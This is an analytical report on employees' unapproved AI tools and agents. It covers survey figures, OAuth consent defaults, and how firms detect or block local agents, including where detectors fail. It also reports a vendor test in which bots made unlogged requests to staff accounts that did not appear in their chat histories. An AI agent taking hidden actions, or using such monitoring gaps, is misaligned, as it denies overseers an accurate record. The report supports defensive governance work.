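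Software that records what employees do doesn't depend on them to report their AI use honestly. According to BeatMask's summary of a 2026 report by the security company Netskope, employees at the average company sent sensitive data to AI tools in breach of policy 223 times a month, about twice as often as a year earlier. However, this figure counts breaches, not employees, so a few careless people could be responsible for most of them. Some of the breaches may also have involved approved tools.

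### Okta's figure on a wider base

Okta's 52% applies to people who had used AI in the previous three months. Lenovo's survey included people who seldom or never use AI, so it can be used to roughly extend that figure to everyone at a large organisation. About 70% of Lenovo's respondents used AI at least a few times a week and 1% never used it for work, so the share who had used it in the previous three months must be between 70% and 99%.

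If 52% of those recent users had used AI without approval, as in Okta's survey, and nobody else had, then 36% (0.70 × 52) to 51% (0.99 × 52) of all employees would have used an unapproved AI tool at some point. The same calculation for regular use gives 17% to 24%.

The lower ends of these ranges are probably closer to the truth. In Okta's sample 64% used an AI tool at least daily, compared with 45% in Lenovo's, and people who use AI less have fewer occasions to use it without approval. Lenovo's sample is also far from typical of the whole workforce. In a supermarket chain where only a quarter of the staff used AI, Okta's rate would mean that 13% of all staff had ever used it without approval.

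These estimates are well below Microsoft's British figures, and neither survey settles which are closer to the truth. It would help a great deal to ask a random sample of all workers which tools on a list they had used in the past month, in a survey with no industry sponsor.

### How many of these tools are agents?

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a report on AI security, says that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work. This is the most widely repeated figure on shadow agents, and it sounds as if Microsoft asked employees and 29% said yes.

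The 29% figure in Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, not employees in general. Hypothesis Group ran the survey for Microsoft between 16 July and 11 August 2025, according to the report's notes. Microsoft doesn't give the wording of the question, so it is unclear what the respondents were estimating, or whether they were estimating at all. They may have estimated how many of their colleagues used unapproved agents. If so, the 29% is a guess by people who have difficulty seeing such agents, which is the report's main theme.

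The survey also took place more than a year before Meta and OpenAI launched the personal agents that employees can now set up in a few minutes. The true figure could be higher today, even if 29% was too high at the time.

Other security companies have nonetheless repeated the number as a fact about employees. LevelBlue, which sells security services, quotes it alongside its own observation that some customers have tens or even hundreds of unapproved AI agents. The observation is more useful, because LevelBlue has presumably looked at those customers' systems. But LevelBlue doesn't say how many customers have none, so the observation can't be turned into a rate.

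In Okta's survey, 68% of workers said they used AI agents and 62% said they used chatbots, but many of the 68% have probably never used software that takes actions by itself. Okta's questions gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of an agent, and Copilot can mean a chatbot that drafts text or an agent that carries out a task in several steps, depending on the product and its settings. Okta also didn't report how many of the unapproved tools were agents.

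In BlackFog's survey, 51% of respondents said they had connected or integrated AI tools with other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval. Such a connection lets a tool reach company data, though many connected tools only read and summarise. Slightly fewer respondents (49%) said they had used an unapproved tool. Some must therefore have connected a tool that the firm had approved, or else they understood the two questions differently.

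There is no sound estimate of the share of employees who run shadow agents. That share must be smaller than the share who use any unapproved AI, and in 2025 it was probably much smaller. The Australian infrastructure leaders who called their staff's unapproved AI "just chat" said so before the most popular personal agents existed.

### Muse and dots at work

The best recent evidence on agents comes from monitoring software. Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that also holds the user's data (SecurityWeek, *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*, 2026). People downloaded Muse 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026).

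Some of those people took Muse to work. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites Jazz Security data showing that Muse "touched corporate data" at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. OpenAI's dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks, which is close to the 17% or so that Muse would have reached by then if it had grown at a steady rate.

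Jazz sells software that looks for sensitive data leaving a firm. Startupim's directory entry, *Jazz Security · raw details*, describes software that monitors activity on devices and in cloud apps for mid-sized and large organisations. The companies in the data are presumably Jazz's customers. They may be more careful than most, since they pay for this monitoring, but they are also large enough that at least one employee is likely to try any popular new product.

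Lorica doesn't give the number of companies or define "touched". Jazz says its software examines the data, systems and people involved in each data flow, so "touched" most likely means that the software detected company data passing to or from Muse at least once. If so, a firm where one person pasted in a paragraph of a contract would count the same as a firm where the whole sales team had connected their mailboxes.

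This makes it very hard to estimate the share of employees from the share of companies. In a group of 100 firms with 1,000 staff each, one Muse user at each of 39 firms would be enough to produce Jazz's figure, and those users would make up 0.04% of the workforce. If everyone at those 39 firms used Muse, the share would be 39%. The true share is probably much closer to the bottom of that range, but the data can't show how close. Fortune (2026) reports that around 70% of organisations believe they have shadow AI, which is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a single employee using one unapproved chatbot is enough to make that belief true.

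Jazz's data is more informative about how fast an agent can spread. An agent that did not exist at the start of September had handled company data at more than a third of these firms by the second half of October. Lorica notes that Muse kept spreading after a researcher publicly disclosed a security flaw in it about two weeks after launch. That may be weaker evidence of indifference to the flaw than it sounds, because if Jazz counted every company where Muse had ever appeared, the total could not have fallen even if many people had stopped using it.

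Dots reached nearly a fifth of these companies before the default setting changed. The figure covers the first two weeks, which ended in mid-October, about five weeks before the change. Large organisations still had to opt in at that time.

That isn't necessarily all shadow use, though. Lorica adds that 85% of the companies had already approved ChatGPT, and some of their administrators may have enabled dots on purpose. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) describes dots as a consumer-facing product, so other employees may have used a personal subscription for work. Muse has no similar base of approved use at most firms, as far as anyone has reported, so its 39% is probably the better indicator of unapproved agents.

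### Why employees do it

Convenience and habit are the most common reasons. Among the workers in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Fewer said the approval process was too slow or difficult (57%) or that the approved tools didn't meet their needs (49%). People could give several reasons.

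Many employees got into the habit of using AI at home and continued it at work. Janke reports that 89% of people who use AI in their jobs first used it outside work. In Microsoft's British survey, 41% said they used consumer tools because they were familiar with them from their personal lives, compared with 28% who said their employer offered no approved option.

Okta found that most people who use AI without approval say their colleagues do too, while PagerDuty found that many workers would rather not tell anyone. Both can be true if people are open with their immediate colleagues and quiet with the IT department. The junior auditor may have shown the invoice program to the whole team without anyone thinking to tell the person who looks after the firm's systems.

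Managers are often part of the reason. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and top executives, and 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents, thought speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents believed that their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. A junior employee who sees a director paste a client's accounts into a personal chatbot learns more from that about what the firm actually allows than from its written policy.

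Ignorance of the rules seems to play a smaller part, but the survey results differ on how small. Only 6% of Okta's unapproved users said they hadn't known they needed approval. In PagerDuty's survey, 29% of people who used AI for work said they might hide it because they were unsure whether it was allowed. People may also be reluctant to choose an answer that makes them look uninformed, especially when they can choose one that blames a slow approval process instead.

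### Does an approved tool reduce unapproved use?

The case for default-on AI features in approved software depends partly on why employees use AI without approval. If they use outside tools because they have no approved alternative, many should switch once their employer provides a good one. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these surveys followed the same workers before and after their employer provided a tool.

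Companies might be able to reduce some of this unapproved use. BlackFog found that 63% of employees considered it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option, and they might change their minds if it provided one. Half of the unapproved users in Okta's research said the approved tools fell short, and they might switch to better ones. A faster approval process could persuade others.

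Microsoft's survey allows a rough estimate of how much providing an approved tool might reduce unapproved use. If the 28% who mentioned the lack of one are a share of the unapproved users, and all of them but nobody else would stop once they got one, unapproved use in the sample would fall from 71% to about 51%. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but would still leave half the workforce using unapproved AI. It is generous to assume that all of the 28% would stop, since people who have used a consumer chatbot for a year may prefer to keep it.

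People who have approved tools often use others as well. Nearly 40% of the American workers in IBM's survey preferred outside tools because of their features. James Simcox, the chief technology officer of the financial company Equals Money, said in TechRadar's *AI security is identity security* that the company had approved some agents but employees still did plenty that wasn't allowed. BlackFog's 34% who use free versions of approved tools could presumably have had the same product with the firm's protections.

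Jazz's data supports this. If the figures for ChatGPT and Muse cover the same companies, at least 24% of them had both approved ChatGPT and had Muse handle their data, since the two shares, 85% and 39%, add up to 124%. That overlap is at least three in five of the companies where Muse appeared. Approving a chatbot evidently didn't keep an outside agent away. But this wasn't quite a fair test, because a chatbot that only responds to questions is a poor replacement for an agent that runs overnight.

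An approved tool could increase unapproved use in some firms. In PagerDuty's survey, 40% of those who brought AI into their jobs said they did so after their organisation formally introduced or approved AI tools. Someone who learns from the approved assistant that AI can draft a report may then look for a tool that can also send it. None of the surveys measured whether this happens, and approved tools could easily reduce unapproved use more than they increase it.

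OpenAI's change of default on 18 November offers a chance to find out. From that day, employees at many Enterprise customers could use an agent much like Muse inside their firm's own workspace. Jazz, or any company with similar monitoring, could compare how many employees used Muse before and after the change, both at those firms and at firms that didn't get dots. It would have to count employees and not just companies, because the published figures would show no change at a firm where 50 employees used Muse in October and two used it in December.

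## How do unapproved agents reach company systems, and can firms detect or block them?

Most unapproved agents reach company systems through an employee's own access. The employee connects a cloud agent to a work account, runs an agent on a work laptop, or builds one inside a platform that the firm has approved. Firms can find many of these agents and block some. They have the most control over agents that need a permission grant or run on a platform the firm manages, and the least over home-made agents on laptops.

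### Connecting a cloud agent to work email

When a payroll clerk connects an outside agent to her mailbox, the agent acts as her through delegated access. This means it can do only things that she can do herself and has agreed to let it do. The emails it sends come from her address, so a client can't tell which of them she wrote.

The firm's consent settings determine whether she can make this connection alone. She can approve the app for her own account if the firm allows user consent. If it requires administrator consent, the app can't reach her mail until an administrator approves it.

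Microsoft has tightened its default for outside apps in three steps. In June 2025, it announced that these apps would need an administrator's consent to reach files and sites (Microsoft, 2025). *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (Microsoft, 2025) extended the requirement to email, calendars and Teams chats that autumn. Microsoft (2026) added contacts and tasks for the summer of 2026.

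Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* describes the resulting policy, which new tenants get automatically. Employees can still consent to many permissions themselves, but not to a long list that includes reading mail, calendars, chats and shared files. Six popular mail apps, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird, are exempt. Under this policy, the clerk needs an administrator's approval to let a new agent read her mail through an ordinary permission grant.

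However, existing grants keep working. If the clerk connected her agent in September 2025, it can still read her mail today, and it needs an administrator's approval only if it asks for new or broader permissions. Firms that chose a different consent policy aren't affected. The published list leaves out Mail.Send, the permission to send email as the user, so apparently an employee can still grant it without an administrator's approval. An agent with only that permission could email the wrong client, even though it couldn't read the inbox.

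Muse and dots launched almost a year after the email rule took effect. Even so, Muse handled company data at 39% of the firms Jazz monitored, perhaps because employees pasted the data in or their firms had looser settings.

Some advice to small firms describes a looser default. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, warns that any colleague can give an agent access to their email if nobody has changed the setting since the firm's tenant was created. The warning matches a Microsoft help page that Heaton quotes, but that page conflicts with the newer policy. The dated notices are better evidence of what happens at firms that let Microsoft manage the setting. The warning may still be right for older tenants on another setting, and an administrator would have to check which setting applies.

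Google Workspace, the main alternative to Microsoft 365, is more permissive by default. Its default setting is "Allow users to access any third-party apps", and these apps can request data from any service that the administrator hasn't restricted. If Gmail is unrestricted, a payroll clerk can connect an agent to her mailbox without asking anyone. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* says that access is "blocked by default", but the request process it describes operates only after an administrator has limited third-party apps. Most firms therefore probably have the permissive default.

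When an administrator restricts Gmail, Google revokes the tokens of any app the administrator hasn't marked as trusted, which cuts off untrusted agents that are already connected. If a clerk were using such an agent to answer clients, it would stop that day, and she might not notice until a client called. Microsoft's approach avoids this disruption but leaves old agents in place until someone looks for them.

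Both companies let employees request an app that the settings block. In Microsoft 365, though, an administrator must first set up the request process, and Microsoft warned that employees would otherwise have no way to ask. A firm that never sets it up has in effect banned new mail agents without deciding to. Employees cite slow approval as one reason for using unapproved tools, so the lack of a request form could lead more of them to do so.

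Administrators can check these grants fairly easily. In Entra, an app's permissions page shows them what individual employees have granted. Google's equivalent shows each app, the number of people using it and the services it has requested, usually within 24 to 48 hours. Heaton reckons a first look takes about ten minutes.

But a grant shows only what an agent is allowed to do, and the agent's own history may not record everything it has done. Muse gives the employee an audit trail, but Columbus found no administrator console and no way to export its logs to the employer's security systems. Heaton describes a test by NewCore, which sells controls for AI agents. In the test, two of xAI's Grok Bots made 31 requests to staff accounts over five days while nobody was talking to them, and none of the requests appeared in the bots' chat histories. NewCore knew about the requests because its own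 product made each one wait for approval.

The list of OAuth grants can also be incomplete. An employee may give an agent an API key (a code that lets a program use a service), which doesn't create a grant. Columbus notes that security teams then need records from the service that issued the key.

### Running an agent on a work laptop

An agent on a laptop usually needs no new permissions, because it runs under the account of the person who started it. Microsoft says that local agents have user-level permissions and can reach the files, tools and services on the device. If a junior auditor can open the ledger, so can a coding agent on the auditor's laptop. The ledger's log will probably show the auditor's name whether the auditor or the agent opened it.

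These tools are common among software developers. Canale and Soulis cite a study of nearly 10,000 developer environments by Snyk, which sells security software. It found that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments and 50.8% had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol. Some employers had presumably approved these tools, and payroll clerks probably use them less. Snyk separately reports, using data from customers of its own discovery product, that security teams see "roughly a third" of their organisation's AI.

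Firms have some ways to look for local agents, but each is incomplete. Network monitoring can show that a laptop contacted an AI company, but not which program did so, and it may show nothing when the employee works from home. A model that runs on the laptop itself creates no outside traffic to monitor. A software inventory lists installed products, but the auditor's invoice program is a script with no installer, so the inventory would show only the general-purpose program that runs it.

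### Telling an agent from ordinary software

Firms can also look for programs that behave like agents. An agent typically stays connected to an online service and runs commands between messages. But a lot of ordinary software does this too, including the tools developers use to download and install code.

Canale and Soulis divide what an observer can tell about a program into its behaviour, β, and its identities, ι. Behaviour includes which processes the program starts and when it connects to the internet. Identities are the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same β but different ι.

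A detector that looks only at behaviour gives the same result for an AI agent and a program without AI that behaves identically. It must therefore either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the other program. For example, a script might contact Anthropic's model every few seconds and pass commands to the laptop's command line. If its author replaces Anthropic's address with that of a public library of Python code, the script behaves the same way but no longer involves AI.

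The paper calls this result trivial, and it is close to true by definition. It matters in practice only if real programs resemble agents closely enough. The paper also acknowledges that a more advanced detector might pick up differences in timing, such as the way a model's answer arrives in small pieces, but it doesn't test one.

Their own software, Agent Detector, checks both how a program behaves and what it is. It looks for a program that contacts a known AI service and also runs commands, then adds evidence from settings files, installed software and Windows' records of past activity. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for AI services. The software doesn't read prompts or files, or block anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, the employee gets a notice and has to acknowledge it.

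It was tested five times on one Windows laptop, each time with the same 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. The agents mostly contacted real AI services with invalid keys, so no model answered, and most kept a command line open. Of the harmless workloads, three behaved like the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a script that had inherited an AI setting from the laptop but did not use AI. For comparison, the test also included a check of program names and two simple behavioural rules.

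| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour: a script-running program that has a web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour: any program that has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

With an ordinary user's rights, most of the five runs gave these results. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again raised no false alarms. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The name check missed all the synthetic agents because none was a commercial product, but it did find the real AI tools on the laptop.

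Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. The researchers had also used the same tests to find and fix faults in earlier versions, so five of the 21 cases no longer showed how it would handle something new. It raised no false alarms in nine workloads, but even if those were a random sample of harmless software, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 34% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

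Timing is a bigger problem, because the test scans began seconds after each agent started, while in normal use the software scans once an hour. The authors also scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked on and off, and detected it 15 times (38%). For some AI services, the evidence linking a connection to the service lasts only a few minutes. Agent Detector also missed all three extra cases that the authors built around its known weaknesses.

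It did better with ordinary commercial tools. On the same laptop, it correctly reported the status of nine real AI tools, including some the owner had uninstalled. But "active" didn't always mean the tool was in use, because two AI apps kept background services running even when nobody had opened them. A firm-wide count of active agents could therefore be too high for some products and too low for home-made ones.

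The paper suggests trying the software across a real workforce, with the notices switched off at first. The trial would show how many unapproved agents the software finds and how often it would interrupt someone for no reason. It would be even more useful if the firm also asked a sample of employees, in confidence, which agents they ran, because the software can't count the agents it misses.

### Blocking agents on laptops

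Microsoft's tools look for specific agents by name. In May, Microsoft (2026) launched Agent 365, a product for keeping track of a firm's agents. The first agent it looked for on laptops was OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own machines. By late August, Microsoft (2026) listed seven agents that its Shadow AI page could detect, but it could block only OpenClaw. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) includes a separate list of 23 local agents, mostly coding tools. Microsoft can detect all 23 and block seven.

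To use the Shadow AI page, a firm needs Windows laptops enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. It also needs Microsoft's Defender security software and a Microsoft E5 licence, and it has to opt in to a preview programme. The accountancy firm may well have none of this.

The page shows when people first and last used an agent, and on how many devices. With an additional network service, it also shows how much data the agent sent and received. An administrator could learn that an agent had sent an unusual amount of data, but not whose accounts were in it. Microsoft also says that Defender can show whether an agent has "auto-approve" settings, which helps a firm find agents that act without asking for approval.

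Blocking agents can also interrupt legitimate work. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes a policy that cuts a laptop off from company resources if it has an unwanted app on it, even when the agent isn't running. An auditor could lose access to email and the ledger in the middle of tax season because of a coding tool last opened in June. Access returns once the auditor removes the app and the laptop passes a new check. The policy identifies apps rather than agents, and it can't select every kind of software in which an agent may run.

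The same guide describes a more precise control that limits which folders and network connections an agent can use. A firm could let a coding agent work in one project folder and keep it away from stored passwords. Windows enforces the limit, but only for agents whose developers have built in support for it, starting with coding agents from GitHub and OpenAI. The control therefore helps firms limit the agents they have approved, but does little about a script an employee wrote at home.

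Canale and Soulis oppose blocking before a firm knows what its employees use, because they expect it to push people towards personal devices and other channels that are harder to monitor. Heaton expects a complete ban to make people forward work email to personal accounts. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source measured how often employees do these things.

### Building an agent inside an approved platform

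If the firm had approved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making custom agents, and the junior auditor had built the invoice agent there, the agent would be much easier to find. Microsoft says that Defender detects every custom Copilot Studio agent in a tenant and helps identify misconfigured ones, if the firm has the right licences and has opted in to the preview.

An agent like this may act under the auditor's identity or its own. Microsoft distinguishes agents with delegated access from those with their own credentials and permissions. An agent using the auditor's access might be able to open every client file that the auditor can. If the agent has its own identity, the firm could limit it to the ledger, record its actions separately and shut it off without locking out the auditor. But it may keep running after the auditor leaves, so somebody has to take responsibility for it.

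Before anyone builds an agent, the firm can decide who may use the platform and which data their agents can reach. It can also require a review before an employee shares an agent with colleagues or lets it run on a schedule. Neither measure requires the firm to detect suspicious activity on a laptop.

Agent 365 brings agents from different platforms into one inventory. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the product's launch in May. When administrators connect platforms from companies such as Amazon, Google, Salesforce and OpenAI, the agents on them receive their own identities in Entra. Microsoft expects to finish adding these identities in December. The inventory shows who owns an agent and which tools it uses. For some platforms, it also records what someone asked the agent to do, what the agent did and whether it succeeded,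 which is much more than a firm can learn from a permission grant.

An inventory of 50 million agents is large, but it may still be incomplete. Microsoft doesn't say how many of these agents are still in use, or how many were unknown to the firm before the inventory listed them. The counting method could also greatly affect the total. According to Canale and Soulis, Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as a separate agent. If the inventory did the same, one coding tool on 100 laptops would add 100 agents to the total.

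Such an inventory can miss agents on platforms that nobody has connected, on personal devices, or in products that Microsoft doesn't support. The payroll clerk's mailbox agent would appear in Entra's record of permission grants but not necessarily among the registered agents, so an administrator has to check both.

A firm can roughly estimate how many agents its inventory misses by comparing it with another source. If monitoring software finds 40 agents and 30 of them are in the inventory, the inventory is perhaps 75% complete. The true figure is probably lower, because agents missing from the inventory are often hard for the software to find too.

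### How fast unapproved tools could multiply

Finding an agent doesn't remove the scripts and automations it has already created. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show how these could build up. If *X* is the number of unapproved tools of this kind in a firm, then next month's number is:

*X*(*t*+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) *X*(*t*) + ρ*A*(*t*)

Here δ is the share of tools that the firm retires or people abandon each month. The share of tools that are themselves agents is φ, and each of these agents creates σ new tools a month. *A* is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of these employees creates ρ tools a month.

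In the paper's illustration, almost every employee eventually uses such agents and creates one tool every two months (ρ = 0.5). Existing tools produce new ones equal to 10% of the total each month (σφ = 0.10). If 5% of tools disappear each month, the total keeps growing by at least 5% a month. If 15% disappear, it settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee, or 2,000 at the accountancy firm. That is still ten times the level in the example without agents.

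Canale and Soulis make a theoretical argument without measurements, and they chose the numbers only to show how their model works. The model leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. The most uncertain number is σ, because they know of no measurement of how often agents create further tools without human involvement. A firm could start to measure this by counting its scripts and automations twice, a few months apart, and recording whether a person or an agent created each new one.

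## How strongly do defaults steer employees and IT administrators?

Defaults often considerably affect what people choose, but the effect varies so much that an average from other contexts is a poor guide to any one AI feature. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the share of people who end up with an option is on average about 27 percentage points higher when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. Thinner evidence on firms suggests that many keep their suppliers' defaults, though administrators change visible on/off settings more readily than obscure ones. A feature that the administrator leaves on may still do nothing until an employee uses it, so the effect of its default depends on both the administrator and the employee.

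### Why people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three possible reasons defaults influence people: ease, endorsement and endowment. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss, which tends to weigh more heavily than an equal gain.

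If administrators keep defaults mainly because changing them takes effort, more firms will keep Copilot Chat, which takes four separate steps to remove, than dots, which an administrator can usually turn off with one switch. If administrators keep defaults mainly because they see them as recommendations, those who trust Microsoft to know which settings are safe will leave them alone, while those who think it is trying to sell more Copilot licences will check them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

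Loss aversion predicts that firms will opt out of dots more often before they go live than after staff have come to rely on them, even if the switch is just as easy to find, because opting out early takes nothing away from staff.

The same causes can discourage employees from using the feature. The payroll clerk has to set up her own dot, so effort and habit both favour carrying on as before. But when dots appear in the firm's ChatGPT workspace, she may assume the partners approve of them, even though nobody at the firm made a decision. Copilot Chat needs no setup, so effort is less of an obstacle, but employees can still easily ignore the button.

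### The average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, drawn from 35 articles and covering 73,675 people. One comparison supplied more than half of the people, so the evidence is narrower than the total suggests. On average, the opt-in and opt-out groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average.

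A standard deviation means little for a choice between yes and no, so for those studies the researchers converted the shares with this formula:

*d* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₂) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₁)

Here *p*₁ is the share of people who have the option when they must opt in, and *p*₂ is the share when they must opt out. Solving the formula for *p*₂ with *d* = 0.68 gives the share that an average effect would produce for different values of *p*₁.

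| Share with the option under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 28 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |

The average difference in the 38 yes-or-no comparisons was 27 percentage points. A summary from Columbia Business School describes this as people choosing the preselected option "27 percent more often", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. If 30% of people would opt in, a gain of 27 percentage points raises the share to 57%, while a 27% increase would raise it to only 38%.

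The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect and two found the reverse. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes a reversal from research on vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Among parents deciding for their sons, 75% chose the vaccine when they had to opt in, but only 52% when they had to opt out. The confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 is a range for the average effect, so a software company can't use it to predict the effect of its next default.

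Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. They also had larger effects where the design suggested a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. The effort of switching away from the default made no detectable difference, which casts doubt on the idea that a simpler off switch would solve the problem.

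That finding about effort is weak, though. Two people rated each study's design for how far each cause was likely to apply, and the researchers acknowledge that few studies deliberately varied the difficulty of opting out. That difficulty can vary a lot in practice. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, then began to require a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* compared interventions that act through six mental processes to make a behaviour easier or harder, and those that changed effort had the largest average effect (*d* = 0.52). It seems safer to assume that a hidden or complicated off switch does keep some features on.

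Opt-in defaults steer people too. In an organ donation experiment that White and colleagues describe, 82% of people agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when it wasn't. When there was no default and people had to choose, 79% agreed. Most of the 40-point gap therefore came from people who would have agreed if they'd had to choose. A low opt-in rate for an AI feature could likewise mean that firms don't want it, or that their administrators never considered it.

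### The dispute over publication bias

Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether published studies exaggerate the effect of defaults, which could happen because researchers and journals prefer results that show an effect. If anything, the studies seemed to understate it. Their method estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average effect to 0.80. But they advise caution, because one of their tests can mislead when results vary this much.

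A bigger dispute concerns nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results went unpublished, and got a corrected average of 0.04.

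Both papers class defaults as "structure" nudges, which change how options are arranged. The estimated effect of these nudges fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. They don't estimate the effect of defaults alone. If 0.12 were right for software, a feature that 30% of firms would switch on themselves would be on in about 36% of firms under an opt-out default, or about 51% at the top of the range.

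Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average comes largely from the correction's assumption that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If the centre of that curve is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published effects are positive, so under this assumption, many negative results must be missing. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work as intended have an average effect of 0.26.

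Combining such different interventions also makes the average hard to apply to a software release. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the data include text messages telling teenagers to go to bed and a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta. They also suggest that researchers may not publish studies of defaults because everyone already expects a large effect, which would make the published average too low.

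More recent work hasn't settled the matter. In *Signal vs. Noise*, Stehlík (2025) describes an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The average effect of nudges was again indistinguishable from zero after correction, but most of the meta-analyses were of poor quality. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about nudges meant to protect the climate.

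This dispute is a good reason not to treat 0.68 as the effect of an AI default. It is weaker evidence that such defaults have no effect, because the corrected averages include many interventions that have little in common with a feature that stays on until someone turns it off.

### How much time people have

White and colleagues think the time people have to decide explains some of the variation. In their experiments, people who had earned an extra 10 cents could donate it to charity, and donating was the default for some of them. Some had two seconds to decide, and others had as long as they liked. The researchers pooled these experiments with their pilot studies, 2,359 people in all, and found a large difference.

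| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping the money was the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| No limit | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

Some people may not have managed to click on the other option within the two-second limit, which would make the default look more persuasive than it was. People without a limit also decided quickly, taking about six seconds in the two experiments for which the paper gives an average. The stakes were tiny, and White and colleagues suspect that larger donations might produce different results.

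The experiments are a fair comparison for an employee who clicks through a pop-up with a box already ticked, but less so for an administrator who has two weeks to respond to a notice. The administrator may still give the notice only a minute of thought, especially if the same message lists nine other changes. An administrator who never opens the message makes no decision at all, and a longer notice period will help only if it makes someone more likely to read it.

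In an experiment with a broadly representative American sample, telling people about the time limit reduced the two-second default's advantage from 65 points to 46. The researchers suggest that the warning led people to correct for the way the choice was presented. A clear notice such as "this will turn on unless you act by 18 November" might therefore weaken the default slightly.

*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or whether they are told about the nudge. If that is right, a clearer notice will mostly affect administrators who would have refused the feature had they known it was coming.

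### Whether the effect lasts

The best-known success of defaults is in pension enrollment. In a study that White and colleagues cite, 86% of new employees joined their employer's retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. But the long-run effect on savings is much smaller.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The methods of early studies would have put the average rise in saving at 2.6% of income. When the researchers followed what employees did, including what happened to their savings when they left, they estimated a rise of 0.6% of income, which is 77% less.

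Part of this decline occurred because employees who had to sign up for themselves contributed less at first but raised their contributions faster, so the two groups moved closer together. Similarly, an administrator who begins with an AI feature off may turn it on six months later because staff keep asking for it. The difference between opt-in and opt-out would then be largest just after release.

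Employees also accepted the default less often each time it raised their contributions. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first automatic increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 60% or more accepted, perhaps because the increases were less noticeable. Vendors add AI features repeatedly, so an administrator who accepts the first may start to refuse them after the third or fourth. But an administrator who receives dozens of notices may stop reading them.

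The remaining causes are specific to pensions. Many employees left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. By contrast, a tenant's software settings stay in place when the administrator leaves, and the next administrator may even mistake an old default for a deliberate choice.

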